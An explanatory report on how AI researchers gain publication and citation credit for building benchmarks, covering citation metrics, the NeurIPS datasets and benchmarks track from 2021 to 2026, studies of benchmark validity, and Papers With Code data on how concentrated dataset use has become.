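# Academic publication and citation rewards for building new AI benchmarks

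## How AI researchers earn credit and what a benchmark is

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its builders usually announce it in a paper. Other researchers who run their own systems on the benchmark then cite that paper, and citations help academics get hired and promoted. Building benchmarks is therefore one way to earn a reputation in AI research, alongside inventing methods and proving theorems. However, much of the work comes after the paper, such as correcting faulty questions and keeping the software running, and it may not lead to a paper.

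### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a benchmark as having four parts: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks the systems. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of images a system gets right. One portion of the data is used to train the system, and the other is held back to test it. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often include only the test portion because the models are already trained.

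Here is an invented test of five questions. Each answer that matches the key earns one point, and the score is the total divided by five.

| Question | Answer key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury | Mercury | Venus |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
| How many sides has a heptagon? | 7 | 8 | 7 |
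| In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1991 | 1990 |
| Score | | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |

Model A leads with 60%, which is the state of the art (SOTA) on this test if nobody has published a better score. But the answer key is wrong, because the capital of Australia is Canberra. When somebody corrects the key, Model A falls to 40% and Model B takes the lead with 60%. Most real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items, so one wrong answer in the key affects scores far less, but the leading systems' scores can also be very close. Validation means checking that the items are correct and that the test measures what its authors claim. Maintenance is the longer job of keeping a published benchmark correct, runnable and current.

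Benchmarks also become less useful as methods improve. Current methods read about 99.87% of the MNIST digits correctly, so the test can no longer separate a good new method from a good old one. This problem, called saturation, creates a steady demand for new benchmarks.

The arrangement goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for years of grand promises about machine translation and vision and wanted to know whether the work was getting anywhere. It set concrete problems, released data, and scored the results on data that the researchers had not seen. What started as a funder's check has become the usual way to justify a new method in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The method should beat the SOTA on a relevant benchmark. (Critics call research that aims at little else SOTA-chasing.)

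### Capability and safety

A capability benchmark measures how well a system performs tasks, such as answering questions or fixing code. A safety benchmark measures how far a system behaves harmfully or could contribute to harm. Both can use the same scoring method. For example, replacing the five questions above with five requests for help with a crime, and awarding a point for each refusal, would make a small safety benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions of this sort.

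Yu and colleagues distinguish capability scores, which describe performance, from safety scores, which carry a judgement about harm. OpenAI's GPT-5 produces more coherent and better-informed text than its much older GPT-2, so it scores higher on capability. It may still score worse on safety, because GPT-2 was never able to help anyone design a weapon.

The same example shows why safety and capability benchmarks can be hard to tell apart. A model with enough knowledge of chemistry to tutor a student also has knowledge that would help a poisoner, so a set of hard chemistry questions could count as either kind of benchmark, depending on what its creators want to find out. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of how safety scores relate to general ability, reports a close connection between capability and many safety properties, and finds it hard to predict which safety benchmarks will be exceptions.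 Anyone who compares the credit for safety and capability work has to sort the papers first, and how they classify a few borderline, very highly cited benchmarks could change the result.

### Papers, venues and preprints

In most sciences, important papers appear in journals. In computer science they appear mainly at conferences, where other researchers review full papers to a fixed deadline and the organisers publish the accepted ones as proceedings. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) sets out advice from the Computing Research Association, a professional body, that conference papers are "on par with or preferred to journals". It also lists datasets and benchmarks, along with books, software and patents, as other high-impact ways of sharing research. Some departments act on this advice. According to the *CS Department Tenure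 Guidelines* at Swarthmore, an American college, the department sends the association's document to the tenure committee with a candidate's file.

The best-known general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that prominent AI conferences accept roughly 25% to 35% of submissions.

Not every country has followed. *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer scientists in Hungary must choose at the start of their careers between journal papers, which count towards a doctorate and grants at home, and top conference papers, which count abroad. At the Technion in Israel, by contrast, doctoral students need a first-author paper at a top-tier conference before defending a thesis. Where a paper appears within a conference also matters. When Tapolcai and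 colleagues counted Hungarian papers at leading conferences, they included only the main programme, removing workshop papers and demos by hand. Since 2021 NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, alongside its main track for general research papers. Papers from both tracks appear in the same proceedings (NeurIPS, 2026).

Review takes months, and many authors post a public version of the paper, called a preprint, before it ends. NeurIPS hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other but allows preprints because, according to its handbook, they give authors a public date for their work and let everyone else read it sooner (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers there treat a preprint as prior work, just as they would a published paper. A benchmark can therefore gain users and citations before any conference accepts it, or after one rejects it. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference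 Analysis*, a tabulation by one individual, lists a rejected ICLR submission with 19,629 citations, but that is an extreme outlier. The median rejected ICLR paper has one citation, and the median paper accepted as a poster has 12.

Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor, in all fields, from 121 countries. Weighted by the number of researchers in each country, about 62% of the policies mentioned the number of publications and about 27% mentioned citations. The second figure is low given the reputation of citation counts, but a committee can look up a candidate's citations even if the policy doesn't mention them.

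One employer advertising on the NeurIPS website explicitly asks for a strong record of papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In the neighbouring field of software engineering, *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes a belief that a new PhD needs ten good papers to get an interview in either academia or industry. None of these sources covers benchmark creators specifically. It is reasonable to infer from how the system works that a successful benchmark leads to a job, but direct evidence is scarce.

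### Counting citations

A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it among their references. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses citation density, which is the number of citations, excluding self-citations, divided by the days since release. A paper with 1,000 citations after 2,000 days has a density of 0.5 a day, while one with 600 citations after 400 days has a density of 1.5 and so has gathered citations three times as fast, despite its lower total.

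A few papers receive a large share of all citations and most receive few, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. In the tabulation of conference papers, NeurIPS posters average about 110 citations each, but the median is 14, so the average is a poor guide to what a researcher can expect from a new benchmark.

The h-index is the usual measure of a researcher's whole career. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, defining it as the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose six papers have 900, 40, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations, the first being a popular benchmark, has an h-index of 4. The four most cited papers each have at least 4 citations, but the fifth has only 4, one short of what an h-index of 5 requires.

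If the benchmark becomes ten times as popular and reaches 9,000 citations, the researcher's total climbs from 962 to 9,062, but the h-index stays at 4. If the researcher instead leaves the benchmark alone and publishes one more paper that receives 5 citations, five papers have at least 5 each and the h-index rises to 5. By this measure, the researcher gains more from a modest new paper than from any further success of the benchmark, which is a reason not to spend a year maintaining it.

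Hirsch objected to total citation counts because a few "big hits" with many co-authors can inflate them. He accepted that his h-index would undervalue a person with a handful of enormously cited papers. For physicists he suggested, with large error bars, that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical at tenure, and he warned against basing such a decision on one number. A hit benchmark will count for far more with a committee that looks at total citations than with one that looks at h.

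### Why a benchmark collects citations

Suppose a group has invented a new training method for language models. Reviewers will want to know whether it beats existing methods, so the group runs it on the tests its rivals used, because scores on different tests are not comparable. In the interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three participants who work on language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in privacy reported no such pressure, so it is stronger in some fields than in others, though three people are a small sample.

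The group then has to cite the tests it used. The checklist that goes with every NeurIPS submission tells authors to cite the original paper behind any dataset they use (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors who answer "no" to a checklist question with a good reason don't face rejection for it, but they are clearly expected to cite. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, gives the same instruction. Its example is GLUE, a benchmark assembled from several older ones, for which authors should cite the creators of all the parts. When the next group compares its method with this one on the same tests, it will cite the same benchmark papers.

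If 50 papers in a year propose rival methods and each reports scores on the same four benchmarks, each of those four benchmark papers gains 50 citations. A method paper gains a citation only when another paper builds on it, compares against it or discusses it. A benchmark paper is cited by all the competing papers, however well their methods score, until the benchmark saturates or researchers move to another.

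Under the rule, users cite the original paper. A volunteer who corrects 200 wrong answers in someone else's test therefore gains no citations, unless the volunteer writes a separate paper about the corrections and users cite that too. NeurIPS asks authors to state which version of a dataset they used, but this does not credit anyone for the corrections.

A citation is also weak evidence that a benchmark is used, accepted or well made. Some papers cite a benchmark only in passing, and others cite it to expose its faults. A company that runs a benchmark privately and publishes nothing adds no citation. Chu and colleagues point out that there is no central record of which benchmarks people run, so citations have to stand in for one. They also found no significant correlation between the number of citations a safety benchmark for language models receives and the coding standards of its software.

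Any benchmark could earn credit in these ways, but it is unclear who actually receives it. One open question is whether people who build safety benchmarks earn credit comparable to that of people who build capability benchmarks. Raw citation totals can't answer this, because benchmarks differ in age and fields differ in size and in how much they publish. It is also unclear whether people who check, correct or maintain an existing benchmark earn any credit, since the citations go to whoever wrote the first paper.

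## NeurIPS and its separate track for datasets and benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS created its track for datasets and benchmarks in response to a complaint that AI researchers get credit for models and very little for data. The track's founders cited evidence from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The team, all from Google Research, interviewed 53 people for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. The participants were building AI for uses where a mistake can hurt somebody, such as detecting cancer or preventing suicide. Of these participants, 23 worked in India or mainly on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West African countries.

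Sambasivan and colleagues described "data cascades", in which a problem with the data goes unnoticed and causes trouble much later. In one example, developers trained a system to detect eye disease on very clean images, and it failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Of the participants, 92% reported at least one data cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The researchers thought most of these failures were avoidable and put much of the blame on incentives. Developers knew that data quality mattered, but their field treated data work as a chore and admired the people who invented models.

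The study is only indirect evidence about academic credit. Just nine of the 53 participants worked in universities, while 28 worked in startups and 16 in large companies. They also talked mostly about training data and the data that systems receive in use, and a benchmark is a different product with a different audience. The study shows that neglected data causes damage, but it doesn't show what a researcher gains or loses by publishing a dataset.

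*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), a later interview study, comes closer to that question. It covers 30 people from universities and companies who had each built at least one "fair" dataset. Participants could define fairness for themselves. For some it meant including images from many countries, and for others it included paying data labelers properly. The interviews ran from November 2023 to March 2024, when the NeurIPS track was more than two years old, yet one participant still called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Another said the discipline did not value datasets as contributions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the NeurIPS track but wrote that few venues prioritize dataset work.

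Their participants also described problems that arise after publication. Some datasets consist of links to images or posts, and the links break. The curator then has to notice what is missing and find replacements that keep the dataset's original balance, which can be expensive if the data was hard to collect. One participant said that no university or company wanted to spend millions every year on maintaining such datasets. Curators also struggled to find out who was using their data, because a citation might refer to the data or only to the idea behind the paper.

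The thirty people volunteered to talk about a particularly laborious kind of dataset, so they may well be more frustrated than the average benchmark author, and most of them were in North America and Europe. But they had done this work themselves, and they complained both that new datasets have low standing and that there is too little money and recognition for maintaining old ones. The NeurIPS track was designed mainly to address the first problem.

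### The founders' case for a separate track

Vanschoren and Yeung argued in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (April 2021) that NeurIPS gave people too little reason to work on data. In recent years the conference had accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an independent tally, so the two groups together would have made up less than 1% of the total.

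Vanschoren and Yeung thought part of the problem was that the reviewing rules suited papers about algorithms. The main track hid authors' names from reviewers. This is easy with a proof, but a large dataset often sits on a website that identifies its owners, and the authors can't always move it to an anonymous site. Datasets also need checks that algorithms don't, such as how the authors collected the data, whether it is biased, and whether it will still be available in a few years.

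They also said that researchers made the shortage worse by continuing to use a handful of famous datasets, even when these were a poor match for real applications, because good results on them helped a methods paper get accepted. Tests on less familiar data were harder to publish, which gave people less reason to create new datasets.

The low count of accepted papers does not prove all of this, because it could also mean that researchers submitted few dataset papers or sent them to other conferences. Vanschoren and Yeung gave no figures for rejections. Their explanation does fit the large number of submissions that arrived as soon as the track opened.

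In the new track, reviewers would know who the authors were. Authors had to explain how they had collected the data, how others should use it, and how they would keep it available and maintain it. Vanschoren and Yeung said that authors were responsible for maintenance, for instance if somebody turned out to own the rights to part of the data. But authors were rewarded with publication on the basis of a maintenance plan, before they had done any maintenance. Audits of existing datasets were also welcome.

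### Growth and acceptance rates

Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021) reported 484 submissions and 174 acceptances over the two rounds of the track's first year. The track's later figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The table compares them with the main track's submission counts, which come from Paper Copilot up to 2024 and from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) for 2025.

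| Year | Submissions to the track | Accepted by the track | Track acceptance rate | Submissions to the main track | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 987 | – | – | 12,345 | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 21,575 | – |

Dashes mark figures missing from these sources. The track's chairs published two accounts of the 2025 round, but neither includes an acceptance rate. NeurIPS does not seem to have published submission or acceptance figures for the track's 2026 round.

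Submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track took two years to double from 484 in 2021, then rose by 84% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The chairs described the early growth as exponential, and a later NeurIPS post overstated it by saying that submissions doubled every year through 2024. Main-track submissions grew by about 38% in 2025, so the datasets and benchmarks track fell from 11.6 submissions per hundred in the main track to 9.2. The chairs thought that the track was starting to stabilise.

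In 2021 the datasets and benchmarks track accepted 174 of 484 papers, or 36%, while the main track accepted about 26%. This gave researchers who could frame a project either way some reason to choose the datasets and benchmarks track. By 2024 the gap had narrowed to half a percentage point. This was at least partly deliberate, because the chairs had set out to align the track's standards and procedures with the main track's, and they presented the matching rate as a first step.

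A track's acceptance rate depends on the quality of its submissions, so benchmark and methods papers can have equal acceptance rates without being equally hard to publish. Suppose each track receives 100 papers and accepts 25, and reviewers always pick good papers over bad ones. If 50 of the benchmark papers are good but only 30 of the methods papers are, a good benchmark paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a good methods paper has an 83% chance. If the numbers were reversed, a good benchmark paper would be easier to publish. Nobody has published the comparison of submission quality needed to tell which case is true.

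The acceptance rate also doesn't account for how long a paper takes to produce. A benchmark may take two years of fieldwork or a few weeks of rearranging existing questions. At the same acceptance rate, a benchmark paper is easier to publish than a methods paper if the average benchmark takes less time to produce than the average new method, and harder if it takes more.

Although its acceptance rate was lower than in 2021, the track accepted roughly 460 papers in 2024, more than two and a half times as many as in 2021 and about thirty times as many as the dozen or so dataset and benchmarking papers that NeurIPS accepted each year before the track began. A researcher deciding whether to build a dataset therefore had a far better chance of publishing it at NeurIPS than in 2020.

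### What reviewers rewarded

By the founders' rough count, 55% of the papers the track accepted in 2021 introduced datasets, 20% introduced benchmarks and 25% introduced both, so about 80% included a new dataset. NeurIPS reported that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. The categories may not match exactly, but there is no sign that the track moved away from new datasets between those years.

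The 84% covers only accepted papers, so it can't show by itself that reviewers preferred new datasets to checking and repairing existing ones. If 84% of submissions also introduced new datasets, reviewers had no preference, and authors weren't submitting audits. That would still be evidence about incentives, but of incentives that act before review, when researchers decide what to work on. The remaining 16% won't all have been audits or corrections, since the track also accepted other kinds of work, such as methods for handling data.

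The track's selection process probably made novelty more important. In 2025 reviewers' scores were higher and closer together than in the main track, and the chairs offered two reasons. One was that a dataset is seldom simply wrong. A broken proof in a paper on a new algorithm gives a reviewer an obvious reason for a low score, whereas a collection of labelled bird recordings may be dull or too small but usually matches its description. The other was that people disagree about what a dataset is worth. A dataset that fills a gap for a small research community might be as valuable as one on a problem that thousands of people study, and reviewers have no agreed way of comparing them.

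This is the chairs' interpretation, and they did not test it. They also introduced a new scoring system that year, which they said might have affected how reviewers assessed papers. Still, two papers with the same average score could have quite different merits, so the chairs asked the senior area chairs, who each supervise the reviewing of a large batch of papers, to rank the papers in their batch. The 41 senior area chairs covered 1,995 submissions, or about 49 each. They had to write a detailed account of the merits of any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

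When few papers contain a disqualifying error, acceptance depends more on what the reviewers and chairs find important. The chairs said they wanted papers to be relevant and have an impact as well as be correct, but admitted that they still had to describe those criteria better. NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers anonymously after the 2025 decisions, and 851 authors replied. Most (58%) agreed that the track's new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, but 25% said that the quality of reviewing needed to improve. Some of that 25% felt that reviewers put too much emphasis on new methods and too little on usefulness in the real world, though NeurIPS did not say how many.

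In the same survey, 11% of the 155 reviewers who replied had judged the dataset from the paper alone, without looking at the data directly. A reviewer who does this will not find a wrong answer in the key, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia in the earlier example. The true share could well be higher, because the 155 were a small part of the track's 2,680 reviewers, and people who answer surveys about reviewing may be more conscientious than those who don't.

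NeurIPS tightened some rules in 2025. Authors had to put new datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. More than 80% of accepted papers used one of four popular hosting sites. The rules make datasets less likely to vanish, which was one of the founders' worries and one of the curators' complaints. They don't address mistakes that remain uncorrected for years in datasets that stay online.

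### How rigorous published benchmarks are

If conferences mainly reward new benchmarks, researchers may not spend much time showing that their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked at this directly in a review of 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, so its results describe the field in general and not the NeurIPS track alone. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 for relevant words, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 human experts read those papers, dropped the unsuitable ones and recorded how the remaining benchmarks were built.

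Their main concern was construct validity, meaning how well a test's score supports claims about the ability or quality the test is supposed to measure. For instance, the benchmark GSM8K uses grade-school maths problems to measure reasoning in several steps, so its score is misleading if models solve the problems some other way. Bean and colleagues gave the example of AIME, a maths exam that does not allow calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model may do well on it and still go wrong with larger numbers.

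Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though authors could meet that standard just by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better than others did. While 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The reviewers noted that benchmarks for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, often have this problem. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get.

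Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the usual margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. Another model that scores 73% may be no better, and a different set of 200 questions could easily reverse their order on a leaderboard. Calculating the margin takes a few minutes, so it seems more likely that reviewers didn't ask for it than that it was left out to save effort.

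All 445 papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, and almost all had a weakness in at least one of the areas that the experts examined. So authors could publish a benchmark without doing the checks that Bean and colleagues recommend. The study did not include rejected papers, so it doesn't show whether rigour was rewarded, and careful benchmarks may have been accepted more often than careless ones. The percentages are also a bit uncertain. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But even if the true share of papers with statistical tests were 25%, most would still lack them.

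### The change of name in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for the 2026 conference. The organisers define an evaluation as any process, tool or resource that people use to support a claim about an AI system, so a benchmark is only one kind of evaluation. Joaquin Vanschoren, who helped found the track in 2021, was one of the five chairs who announced the change.

Criticism of existing tests is now expressly in scope. A paper can analyse how a benchmark fails, examine whether it has become saturated, audit or reproduce an earlier evaluation, or improve an existing one. It does not have to introduce a model or beat an earlier score, and negative results are welcome. New benchmarks are still in scope "when scientifically justified". New datasets are too, but releasing a large amount of data is no longer enough. Authors must explain what claims the data can support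 and the limits of those claims.

The instructions to reviewers have changed accordingly. NeurIPS asked authors to choose a main type of contribution from a list of eight, including one for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations and another that covers audits of datasets. Reviewers should count exposing a failure as original work, just as they would a new method. For a benchmark, they should ask whether another team could rerun it from the paper. A dataset presented as an end in itself does not meet the standard for originality.

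NeurIPS also hid authors' names from reviewers by default, with an exception for datasets that authors cannot make anonymous. The founders had created the track partly to avoid that rule. Its return makes sense now that many submissions may be analyses with no dataset that would identify the authors, and it makes the track even more like the main one.

Audits of existing datasets have been in scope since the track was first announced in 2021, but the track still filled up with new datasets, so permission to submit audits was evidently not enough. The 2026 version adds a named category for audits and instructions for reviewers on how to value them, which might persuade more people that an audit is worth writing up. The organisers expect the track to attract papers that used to go to the main track, so some of any increase in audits will come from there.

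The reward is still a publication, however, so the track does nothing for a volunteer who corrects a benchmark's files and writes no paper about it. (A corrected version of the MMLU benchmark, which comes up later, is a chance to compare the credit for a correction with the credit for the original.)

### A track for reproductions

NeurIPS added a separate reproducibility track in the same year. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 as an experiment at the ICLR conference. Participants picked a published paper, tried to get the same results and reported what happened. Some universities, including the University of Amsterdam, built courses around the challenge.

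The organisers had to think about credit from early on, because few people will spend months repeating somebody else's experiment without it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that the field usually judges work by its novelty, and that reproductions do not propose new architectures, beat the state of the art or introduce new datasets. In 2021 the founders of the datasets and benchmarks track had complained that the conference did not reward new datasets, but five years later another group of NeurIPS organisers named them among the things that do get rewarded.

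The challenge first published its papers in *ReScience*, a journal for reproductions, and in 2023 it moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prominent journal in the field. TMLR must accept a paper before the organisers consider it for the 2026 track. They then check that it suits the track but do not review it again in full.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for presentation in Sydney on December 10. Judging by the titles, most retest methods, and in two cases a pair of papers examines the same earlier work. Only one title mentions existing benchmarks, and it concerns the reliability of AI agents that use the web. The best paper award went to a study that used AI agents to audit the code behind papers from NeurIPS 2025.

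NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes an experimental track whose papers belong to TMLR's proceedings rather than those of NeurIPS. A TMLR paper is a real publication, and NeurIPS adds a talk or a poster and some attention. Benchmark papers in the Evaluations and Datasets track do appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, and the organisers suggest that track for general findings about evaluation.

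The track also accepts only reproductions of work published at a leading conference or journal from 2025 onwards. This age limit keeps the track relevant, but it excludes new checks of older benchmarks, even those that hundreds of papers still use. Such checks would have to go to Evaluations and Datasets instead.

### Did the track correct the undervaluation?

There is a fairly good case that the track improved publication rewards for new datasets. NeurIPS published about 15 dataset and benchmarking papers a year before 2021, 174 in 2021 and about 460 in 2024. The track's first papers appeared in associated proceedings, but its papers now appear in the main proceedings. The track has also had its own best paper awards since 2021 (NeurIPS, 2025). This is a big improvement for researchers who had a good dataset but nowhere prestigious to publish it.

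The track can't account for all of that growth, because it opened shortly before language models became the focus of much AI research and created a huge demand for tests. Bean and colleagues found only 14 candidate papers from 2018 and 2019 among their 2,189, and the number of benchmarks they included rose every year across the six conferences. Many of the papers in the NeurIPS track would probably have been written anyway and published elsewhere, though there is no good way to tell how many.

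Critics can reply that the track still rewarded novelty. An author once needed a new algorithm to get into NeurIPS and can now get in with a new dataset, but maintaining somebody else's dataset earns as little credit as before. The steady share of new datasets fits this view, as do curators' complaints about maintenance. The track does not deserve all the blame, because a conference reviews papers and has no budget for maintaining a dataset for the next ten years. Zhao and colleagues asked funders to pay for maintenance as well as for new models.

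The track seems to have raised the standing of people who publish datasets and done much less for people who check or maintain them. Even the rise in standing is inferred from papers, because none of these sources covers the authors' careers. Hiring committees may value a paper from the track as much as one from the main track, or they may discount it. An accepted dataset may also go unused, since most researchers rely on a small number of datasets.

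The 2026 round could settle whether reviewers or incentives outside the conference are holding back audits and reproductions. Since every author had to name a type of contribution, NeurIPS can now count how many audits and reproductions it received and how many it accepted. If researchers submitted few of them but reviewers accepted those at the usual rate, the obstacle is what researchers expect supervisors, employers and funders to value. If reviewers rejected most of a large number of submissions, they still prefer new work.

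## Papers With Code and the few datasets that most papers use

A dataset can get into NeurIPS and still have hardly any users. The fullest record of which datasets researchers used came from Papers With Code, a free website that Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started in 2018. It linked machine learning papers to their code, and by early 2019 it also ranked published scores on each task. Someone who wanted the best system for finding objects in photos could look up that task, see which paper had the best score, and download the code. Tian (2019) reported in *AI Study Guide* that users could edit everything on the site and that it kept earlier versions, much as Wikipedia does.

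Papers With Code joined the AI group at Facebook, now Meta, in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). DevClass quoted the founders as saying they joined "to further accelerate our growth". The site gained some official standing when NeurIPS made the site's checklist for sharing code part of the 2020 submission process.

### How SOTA-chasing takes hold

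Suppose a group has a new method for recognising objects in photos. It could test the method on photos from a factory, where it hopes people will use it, or on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos that its rivals use. Reviewers expect a comparison with those rivals, so if the group chose the factory photos, it would have to run the rival methods on them itself and persuade reviewers that the test was fair. ImageNet is the safer choice, even if the factory photos would make a better test. The group reports its ImageNet score, cites ImageNet and, if the score is high enough, gets its paper accepted.

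The next group now has one more score to beat. Once twenty papers on a task have reported ImageNet results, reviewers will wonder why the twenty-first hasn't, and may suspect that the method did badly. Reporting these results began as a convenient habit and has become a requirement, though nobody decided that it should. Researchers then have a reason to work on whatever raises the ImageNet score, including small adjustments that don't help with any other photos. A website that ranks the scores probably speeds this up by showing everyone exactly what number to beat.

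Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that a high score on a famous dataset is some evidence that a method works, and also shows that the researchers can compete at the top of their field. These two kinds of credit are hard to separate, and researchers get the second even when a less famous dataset would suit the problem better.

Despite their criticisms, Koch and colleagues make a good case for shared tests. A rich institution can pay to collect and label the data once, and a small university can then compete without building its own ImageNet. An agreed score also lets researchers settle which of two methods is better without a long argument about theory. Some concentration is necessary, because a field only finds out whether a dataset is good when many people work on it. And some datasets need material that few institutions have, such as medical records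 or logs from self-driving cars.

The argument about small universities is weaker than it looks, because free data doesn't lower the cost of building models, which Koch and colleagues say remains high. The rest of the case is sound up to a point. If everyone working on a task used a single dataset, their results would be perfectly comparable, but they would learn little about how their methods perform on anything else. The disagreement is therefore about how much concentration is too much, and it helps to know how concentrated dataset use is now.

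### Growing concentration from 2015 to 2020

Koch and colleagues published a study of dataset use in the first year of the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. They downloaded Papers With Code on 16 June 2021 and found 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that used them. After removing unreliable entries and small tasks, they measured how concentrated dataset use was in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks.

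The team used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For each task, they calculated the difference in number of uses between every pair of datasets, averaged those differences, and divided by twice the mean number of uses per dataset. This version of the coefficient corrects for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

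Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. Of the six possible pairs, three differ by 60 and three don't differ at all, so the average difference is 30. The mean number of uses is 25, and dividing 30 by twice the mean gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues also found a median of 0.60 across tasks in 2020, so a typical task was about as lopsided as this one.

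After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the four-dataset example, it would rise by about that much if the leading dataset's share of uses went from 62% to 70%. The rise is statistically significant but moderate, and the field was already concentrated. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis it didn't grow there at all.

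Researchers created plenty of new datasets but mostly tested on well-known ones from other tasks, so a shortage of specialised datasets does not explain the pattern. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created for that task. But in more than half of the tasks, borrowed datasets made up at least 57.8% of uses. The extreme case was image generation, where only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset made for that purpose. Language was again different, with borrowed datasets making up less than 27.4% of uses in half of the tasks.

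The popular datasets also came from few institutions. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of its last author, often the head of the group, and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. They left out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular image datasets, because their database of affiliations lacked the dissertation that introduced the two datasets. With them included, seven institutions would have accounted for more than half.

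Koch and colleagues suggested a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them keep gaining standing. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the datasets, and rich institutions may just be able to afford bigger and better ones. They doubted that rewarding people for creating datasets would be enough to change which ones researchers use. They welcomed the NeurIPS track but also wanted funders to give substantial money to dataset builders at poorer institutions.

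### Thousands of benchmarks, many of them barely used

A later copy of the site's data, from July 2022, shows that many benchmarks never caught on. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 language and vision benchmarks across 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more different dates, and the rest had results from one or two.

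Ott and colleagues also counted the papers that used each dataset. The top 10% of datasets in language and the top 5% in computer vision accounted for half of the use in their fields. Part of this concentration comes from age, because papers have had more time to use older datasets. Among datasets with first results in 2018, use was more evenly spread, with the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision accounting for half.

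Papers With Code's records were incomplete, and Ott and colleagues estimated how much was missing. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had either introduced or cited one of them. They read 365 of the citing papers and found that 14 reported a new state-of-the-art result. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would have reported one, but Papers With Code listed only 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Some benchmarks that look abandoned may therefore have been used in papers that nobody added to the site, though Koch and colleagues found that the missing papers tended to have little influence.

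The same check also found that, although the dataset papers were highly cited, only a small fraction of the papers citing them reported any results on the dataset. The rest mentioned it for other reasons. The builder still gets credit for those citations, but a benchmark's citation count can greatly overstate its number of users.

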